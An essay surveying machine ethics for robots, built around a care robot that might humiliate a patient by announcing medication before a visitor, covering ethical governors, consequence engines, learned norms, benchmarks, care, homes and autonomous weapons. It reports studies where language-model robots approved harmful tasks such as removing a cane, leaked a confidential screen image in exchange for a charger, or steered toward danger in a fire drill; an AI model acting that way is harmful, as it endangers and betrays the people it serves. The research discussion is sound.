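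A simple care robot encounters few situations, so its designers can decide in advance what it should do if a patient refuses his medicine. According to Yale Scientific, Wallach calls this operational morality because the moral significance of the robot's actions lies entirely with the people who design and use it. Once designers can't predict what a machine will encounter, it needs functional morality, the ability to make moral judgements without direct instructions. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) noted that hundreds of engineers may contribute to one machine, so perhaps nobody fully understands how its parts will interact. They also accepted that if there are clear limits to what such machines can do, people will have to intervene more in the machines' decisions.

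Autonomy alone is a poor guide to how much moral sensitivity a robot needs. A warehouse robot may plan its own routes all day without encountering private information. The care robot in the armchair case only gives reminders at set times, but it does so in a room where people have things they want to keep private. Its designers can make it more sensitive or give it fewer decisions to make.

### Better perception and world models

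Better cameras and microphones are an obvious way to help a robot detect listeners it would otherwise miss. Suppose the man has a visitor with him for two reminders a week, or 104 a year, and the robot fails to detect the visitor 5% of the time. It will make about five announcements in front of guests each year. If engineers add another detector that also misses 5% of visitors, and the two fail independently, both will miss the same visitor only about once every four years. But they probably won't fail independently, since a guest in the kitchen, out of the camera's view, may also be too quiet for the microphone to detect.

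A world model predicts how a scene will change after each possible action. It could help a robot that fails to foresee humiliating someone because it wrongly predicts how people will react. It won't help if the robot gives the humiliation too little weight, or if its speech module doesn't use the planning software's output.

Wallach also asks how a machine could tell that it was in a morally significant situation, or that it had enough information to decide. More detailed perception doesn't answer this, and it gives the robot more facts to sort through. It also reduces privacy, because the man would be letting a company's sensors record his guests in order to keep a secret from them. The robot would probably have to recognise faces to distinguish his doctor from his neighbour, and it would have to listen to the neighbour's conversation to estimate how well she hears.

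### A separate moral check

Arkin's ethical governor is a program that sits between an armed robot's planning software and its weapons. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan describe its design in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*.

1. The planning software proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns sensor data and mission information into statements it can reason with, such as "the target is in a cemetery".
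3. It compares these statements with constraints from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the attack would break a prohibition, or if no constraint obliges the robot to attack, the governor withholds permission.
4. If the attack passes, the governor estimates the harm to civilians and their property. It looks for a weapon and an aiming point that would keep this harm proportionate to the target's military importance.
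5. If it finds no acceptable option, it blocks the attack, notifies the planning software so that it can make another plan, and warns the operator.

A governor for the care robot would sit between the planning software and the loudspeaker. Its designers might include the constraint "Never reveal a patient's condition when a third person can hear." At four o'clock the planning software proposes an announcement that would reveal a patient's condition. The governor detects another person 1.2 metres from the patient and blocks the announcement, so the planning software proposes waiting. The constraint works even if the planning software gives humiliation no weight, because the governor doesn't trade the prohibition off against punctuality. The governor would also stop a faulty speech module from playing the announcement, as long as all speech passed through the governor.

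But the governor can't help if no sensor detects the visitor, or if its designers never thought of the constraint. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar design, in which a program ranks principles such as "do no harm" and uses the ranking to choose the least unethical action. The program relies on something else to identify which actions conflict with which principles. The robot that misses the humiliation fails at this task, so adding the ranking would not make it more tactful.

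Arkin told Robohub that his group had also developed an "intervening" governor for health care. Parkinson's disease can stiffen a patient's face, so a carer may wrongly think the patient is indifferent. Jaeeun Shim and Arkin designed a small robot to step in when a conversation between patient and carer went wrong, for example if one of them started shouting. A raised voice is fairly easy to detect, but it would be harder to write a rule for a carer who humiliates a patient in a pleasant tone.

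Alan Winfield's consequence engine relies on predictions instead of a list of prohibited acts. According to Robohub's *Ethical robots*, the engine generates the robot's possible next actions, simulates each one in an internal model of the robot and its surroundings, evaluates the results and inhibits the unsafe actions. The robot's ordinary controller then chooses from those that remain. Robohub reports that one version could simulate about 30 actions every half second.

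In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu tested the engine on small wheeled robots in an arena with a "hole" in the floor. One robot had the engine, and others stood in for people about to fall in. When one "human" was in danger, the robot could divert it by driving into its path, even at some risk to itself. When two were in danger, the robot often hesitated. *New Scientist* reported that it saved neither in 14 of 33 runs, and *On internal models part 2* (Winfield, 2014) shows one of these failures. The engine kept re-evaluating the options as the robots moved, so its choice of which "human" to rescue could keep changing.

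A care robot might have the same trouble if a visitor kept going to the kitchen. It would start the man's reminder whenever she left and stop whenever she came back, until she wondered what it was trying to say. Engineers could make it commit to a decision for a few minutes, but then it might start an announcement while the man was alone and finish it after she returned.

To handle the armchair case, the engine would have to simulate what the guest would hear and conclude, as well as where people would move. A language model might make that prediction, but the engine would still need a standard for what counts as a bad result. Suppose the chance of humiliation is 0.8, as in the earlier example. If the engine blocks every action with a chance of humiliation above 0.1, it will block the announcement whatever the value of *w*. If it uses the robot's own utilities instead, the robot with *w*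 at 4 will still speak up.

The fixed limit has a disadvantage too, because it would silence the robot even if the man's heart tablet were hours overdue. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 ethical machines, points out that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension. An engine that only forbids things therefore needs to evaluate silence as one of the robot's actions. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* makes the suitably modest claim that Winfield's design attends to one kind of moral consideration, namely consequences.

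### Learned norms

In a reply to Allen's *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), the philosopher Jonathan Dancy questioned the project of giving machines principles. Like Railton, he thought people respond well to situations without relying on general rules, and that machines might learn to do the same from cases. Machines would have one advantage over children, because engineers might be able to copy one machine's learning directly into another.

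Copying one robot's software to others would spread its mistakes as well as its skills. If a robot that was discreet only when it saw a second cup did well in its trial, the manufacturer could install the same habit in robots in 10,000 homes overnight. Nurses learn separately, so they are less likely to all make the same odd mistake.

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson's work on medication reminders shows how much a robot's decisions depend on the features its designers provide. In 2010, they described a small humanoid robot, Nao, that reminded patients to take their medicine and decided whether to notify a doctor if they refused. It made these decisions using a principle that a learning program had generalised from ethicists' judgements about particular cases. The program represented each case by numbers for how far an action satisfied or violated three duties: to avoid harm, to do good and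 to respect the patient's autonomy.

Under that scheme, a reminder in front of a guest and a reminder in private could easily get the same scores. The tablet does the man the same good either way, and he is equally free to refuse it. Unless someone scores the embarrassment as a harm, adding more cases will not teach the program to distinguish the two reminders.

A system that learns from recordings or text isn't limited to three numbers, so it has a better chance of recognising the humiliation. It can also learn how much weight to give that humiliation by observing how long a good nurse will delay a tablet to spare someone's feelings. But the right weight depends on the setting, and a nurse on a busy ward may speak more freely than she would in a patient's living room. Stenseke argues that developers should build moral machines bottom-up, with careful attention to the human practices the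 machines will join. A robot that had learned these practices perfectly would still need working sensors and a speech module that followed its decisions.

### Asking a person

A robot that isn't sure whether the visitor already knows about the man's condition could ask. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Allen Ren and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind gave robots a rule for when to ask. A language model proposes several actions and assigns each a probability of being right. The researchers use solved examples to set a cut-off that a right action will pass in, say, 85% of cases. If only one action passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks for help.

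Suppose the cut-off is 0.2, and the care robot assigns 0.5 to announcing the tablet, 0.4 to showing a message on its screen and 0.1 to waiting. Two actions are above the cut-off, so the robot asks which to take. But a robot that doesn't recognize that the announcement would be humiliating might assign it 0.98, and then it would speak without asking anyone. The 85% guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it is an average over situations like the solved examples, which may not have included any visitors.

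The robot also has to ask without giving the secret away. "May I mention your medicine in front of your guest?" would embarrass the man almost as much as the announcement. The robot could show the question on a screen that only he can see, or ask him in the morning what it should do when he has company. A remote care worker could answer instead, but if she covers 200 homes and each robot asks one two-minute question a day, she will spend 6 hours and 40 minutes a day answering them.

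Asking is most useful when the robot can represent the humiliation but can't tell how much it would matter to this man. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), the Andersons also recommend keeping people involved where there is no agreement about what is right. That is sensible, but it requires the machine or its designers to identify which questions are controversial.

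### Tests of robots that use language models

Engineers increasingly use language models, some of which also process images, to interpret scenes and plan a robot's actions. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether such models can recognise what a robot should not do. They generated undesirable situations from hospital injury reports and images of real scenes. They also had models write "constitutions", or sets of rules for robots, and amend rules that were too crude. The model's judgements agreed with people's 84.3% of the time when it used the best generated constitution, and less often when it used rules written by people or no rules.

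A follow-up, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), added videos in which a safe scene turns dangerous and the model has to recognise the risk and respond. It also tested whether models respected a particular robot's limits, such as how much it could lift. Both benchmarks draw heavily on injuries, and humiliation doesn't send people to hospital, so a care robot could get every question right and still humiliate someone by announcing the tablet.

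In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt and colleagues (2025) studied discrimination and harmful instructions. They gave language models tasks that a robot might have, such as choosing a facial expression or deciding whom to trust, and varied the description of the person. Models labelled "mute" people, but not "able-bodied" people, as untrustworthy. One model proposed that a robot should look disgusted at people it had identified as Christian, Muslim or Jewish.

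Hundt and colleagues also asked models whether various harmful tasks were acceptable and feasible for a robot. Every model approved at least one task that could cause serious harm. Most approved taking away someone's wheelchair, crutch or cane, and several approved waving a kitchen knife to intimidate office workers or photographing someone in the shower without consent. The models answered in text and didn't control a physical robot. They included GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, which were already old in 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what current models would approve. But taking away a cane is a useful test item because recognizing the harm requires considering what the cane is for.

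*Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Li and Li, 2025) comes closer to the armchair case. It tests whether models can handle sensitive objects, adapt to changes in a physical scene and balance a task against someone's privacy. In the changing scenes, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right only 59% of the time. When a task came with a privacy request, models put the task first in up to 86% of cases. Because they had been told about the request, they are more like the robot that discounts the humiliation than the one that misses it, though some may have failed to see that the task would violate the request.

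Tests with real robots are rarer. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), the company Andon Labs had language models control a wheeled robot that did office errands, such as delivering butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people averaged 95%. In a separate test, the researchers offered a charger to a robot with a low battery in return for a picture of a confidential laptop screen. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a blurred picture, though it may not have realised what the picture showed. GPT-5 refused to send one but revealed where the laptop was. It recognised that the screen was private but not that the laptop's location might be sensitive too.

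*Safety Not Found (404)* (Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated fire drill in which some models directed a robot towards danger instead of an emergency exit. It also warns against treating 99% accuracy as reassuring. A care robot giving four reminders a day with that accuracy would get about 15 wrong in a year. Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. The more lasting problem is that a buyer can't predict much from good scores on injury and navigation about how a robot will behave when someone has visitors.

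### Care

The main dangers of a care robot are that it will invade people's privacy, overrule them or make them dependent on it. Reducing one of these dangers can increase another. A robot that constantly watches a man for falls can detect one sooner, but it also sees him undress.

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) imagine an elderly person who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Fetching it would contribute to an unhealthy choice, but refusing would restrict what an adult may do in their own home. Adam Poulsen, a contributor to the reply to their paper, thinks care robots should adapt to each patient's values, but only within predetermined situations and inherently safe limits. Such a robot might learn that the person values wine in the evening, but a fixed rule would stop it from serving any with a medicine that makes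 alcohol dangerous.

A robot may also have less right to overrule people than a human carer has. Ho's *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* describes Jane, who has fallen on the stairs and says she can get up by herself. Charlie, a stranger, helps her anyway. Ho thinks Charlie has a reason to do this because, as Strawson argued, people expect goodwill from one another and resent indifference. A robot without feelings or consciousness doesn't take part in such relationships, so it lacks this reason, although it can still have reasons that concern Jane's welfare and autonomy. If Ho is right, a robot that learned from recordings of excellent nurses would interfere slightly too much, because it would copy some actions that are justified only between people.

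Dependence on a robot develops slowly, so testers can miss it. A man who relies on the robot for every tablet may stop keeping track of them himself, and may then be afraid to complain about the robot or switch it off. In *Granny and the Robots* (2012), Amanda and Noel Sharkey warned that care robots could also reduce old people's contact with other people. Even a perfectly discreet robot might contribute to this if the man's daughter decided she no longer needed to visit.

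Standards recognise some of these harms. BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, gives embarrassment and humiliation as examples of ethical harm, so following it would have prompted a designer to think about the visitor. But it is guidance, and a company can ignore it. The international standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, is mainly about physical safety. The EU's AI Act will require that people can oversee and stop high-risk systems, but those duties don't apply yet, and not every reminder robot will count as high-risk. A stop button would also be little help to the man in the armchair, because the announcement takes only a few seconds.

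### Shared homes

Family homes are very different from the restricted public domains in which Graff thought artificial moral agents might be feasible. A care home usually has policies, trained staff and somebody to complain to, but a family may have none of these, and its rules are often unspoken and vary between households. In one household everyone knows what the others take for anxiety, while in another a teenager would be mortified if her brother found out that she used acne cream.

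A robot could learn each family's habits, but family members don't always agree. If a father bought the robot and asks where his daughter went after school, obeying the owner and respecting the household's privacy can call for different answers. Learning from whoever speaks to the robot most would favour that person's preferences. Separate settings for each member, with personal information kept private by default, would be fairer, though a small child or a confused grandparent may need somebody else to choose for them. A rented robot would also need one family's private information erased before it went to the next.

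The most serious cases involve abuse. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a woman who has been drinking with her partner and tries to escape in her car after he becomes violent. The car detects alcohol on her breath and won't start. Its designers had a good rule but had not considered this exception. A home robot could do similar harm by telling a violent man which room his wife was in, and his question could sound ordinary. Better perception might help if the robot had heard the argument. Deferring to its owner would be disastrous, because the owner is the man asking.

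### War

The law of war already states many of the relevant norms. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, lists four principles that Arkin's design implements. A weapon must distinguish legitimate targets from others, attack only for some military advantage, minimise unnecessary suffering and use means proportionate to its purpose. Whether a machine can follow these principles depends largely on whether it can distinguish targets and judge proportionality.

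Distinction depends partly on perception, such as telling a rifle from a rake, and a machine may become better at this than a tired soldier. But the law also protects fighters who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and civilians who aren't taking a direct part in the fighting. A man with a rifle may be guarding his goats. To judge what he is doing, a machine needs to understand local life as well as recognise objects.

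Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Software might estimate that a strike has a 0.7 chance of destroying a radar station and would kill two civilians. It can't derive from these numbers whether two deaths are excessive, just as the care robot couldn't derive *w* from its predictions. Arkin's design uses five degrees of military necessity, which the governor compares with the expected harm. People who set the acceptable levels of harm before a mission haven't delegated the moral judgement entirely, but they have made it without knowing the circumstances of each strike, such as whether there is a wedding in the next street.

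Arkin also includes a "responsibility advisor", through which a human operator accepts responsibility for a mission by entering a name and duty number. One person can stop an attack, but overriding the governor's refusal to attack requires a second person's authorisation. This is meant to close what the philosopher Robert Sparrow calls a responsibility gap, in which a machine commits an unlawful killing that nobody intended, foresaw or could control. Misselhorn doubts that it does. Accepting responsibility doesn't give operators control over what happens, since they may depend entirely on information from the machine, and few people can watch a screen for hours and then intervene within seconds.

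Misselhorn's own objection is that soldiers never have a moral duty to kill, even when killing is permissible. Somebody must therefore choose to kill and take responsibility for it, and she concludes that it is wrong to leave that choice to a machine. Arkin thinks that military necessity can turn permission into a duty. She replies that necessity comes in degrees, whereas a duty is unconditional. Her reply isn't decisive, because a duty can begin once necessity reaches a certain degree. A lifeguard, for example, may have no duty to enter the water for a tired swimmer but a clear duty to do so for a drowning one. However, she needs only the weaker claim that many lawful attacks are optional, since a machine would still be making a choice that nobody was obliged to make.

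International law has no specific ban on autonomous weapons. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict. In 2023, its president and the UN Secretary-General called for a treaty by 2026, but states have not agreed on one. A 2023 US directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve every attack. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. The laws of war still apply, and the people who deploy a weapon must be able to use it lawfully, whatever moral software it contains.

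### Whether to build artificial moral agents

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think that engineers should stop trying to build moral reasoning into commercial robots. They distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog in a nursing home is in a morally charged situation, but nobody expects it to make moral decisions. An AI system called Corti listens to emergency calls and warns the operator of a possible heart attack, and the operator decides what to do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that machine ethicists who say robots will inevitably need moral reasoning as they enter hospitals and homes are confusing where a robot works with the decisions people give it.

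Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also think that much of what people call machine morality is just safety. We put guards on lawnmowers and keep chainsaws out of nurseries, but we don't expect either tool to reason about harm. Calling a robot "moral" may lead people to believe that it cares about them. They therefore propose a moratorium on selling robots that are supposed to have ethical reasoning skills, while academics continue to study the subject.

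Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, defend responsible development, using a scale of ethical agents from the philosopher James Moor. Engineers make an implicit ethical agent safe by design, such as a cash machine that dispenses the right amount without representing honesty. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and uses them to decide what to do, and a full ethical agent also has consciousness and free will. Formosa and Ryan interpret the call for safe robots as a proposal to build only implicit agents. They think explicit agents can handle new situations better because such agents can adapt a consideration such as privacy to cases their designers never listed.

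Critics object that people disagree about ethics, so engineers don't know what to program. Formosa and Ryan reply that people still agree on a great deal, including the main principles of medical ethics and the rules of war. This reply is convincing for the armchair case, where a Kantian and a utilitarian would both keep quiet, but less so for the case of the fourth glass of wine. Formosa and Ryan recommend asking which kinds of artificial moral agent suit which settings and purposes, rather than putting moral reasoning in every machine, and they expect early agents to work in a single domain.

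Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to the reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, takes a position between the two. He thinks AI with human-level knowledge of any subject, including social relationships, will need moral knowledge and the ability to make moral decisions. But a care robot in a narrow role can respond to patients' needs without moral reasoning. It might notice that a man is thirsty and bring him water without considering whether it ought to. Winfield is also cautious. He built his robots to study what ethical behaviour requires, and he remains sceptical about using artificial moral agents in the real world.

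The armchair case initially supports the sceptics. If the company replaced the loudspeaker with a wristband that vibrated at four o'clock, the man would get his reminder without his guest learning anything. The wristband would need no camera, no value for *w* and no theory of humiliation. It would prevent all four faults by removing the decision, and it is probably the best solution for a man who can remember what the vibration means.

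The wristband no longer helps if the man becomes forgetful and ignores it, or takes it off. Somebody or something then has to decide whether to speak, how loudly, and what to say if his guest asks. Fabio Fossa, who also contributed to the reply, argues that if a task requires moral agency when a person does it, automating the task means delegating a moral role. The wristband avoids this by changing the task, but a robot that has to persuade a confused man to take a tablet in company is doing much of what a nurse does. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could answer that a nurse should do it. That is reasonable where there are enough nurses, but Poulsen defends moral care robots partly because carers are in short supply worldwide.

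Language models also make the proposed moratorium difficult to apply. It covers robots that are supposed to have ethical reasoning skills, which developers had to build deliberately in 2018. A robot that runs on a current language model can discuss the man's dignity whether or not its manufacturer intended it to. A company could therefore comply by selling the same robot without advertising it as "ethical".
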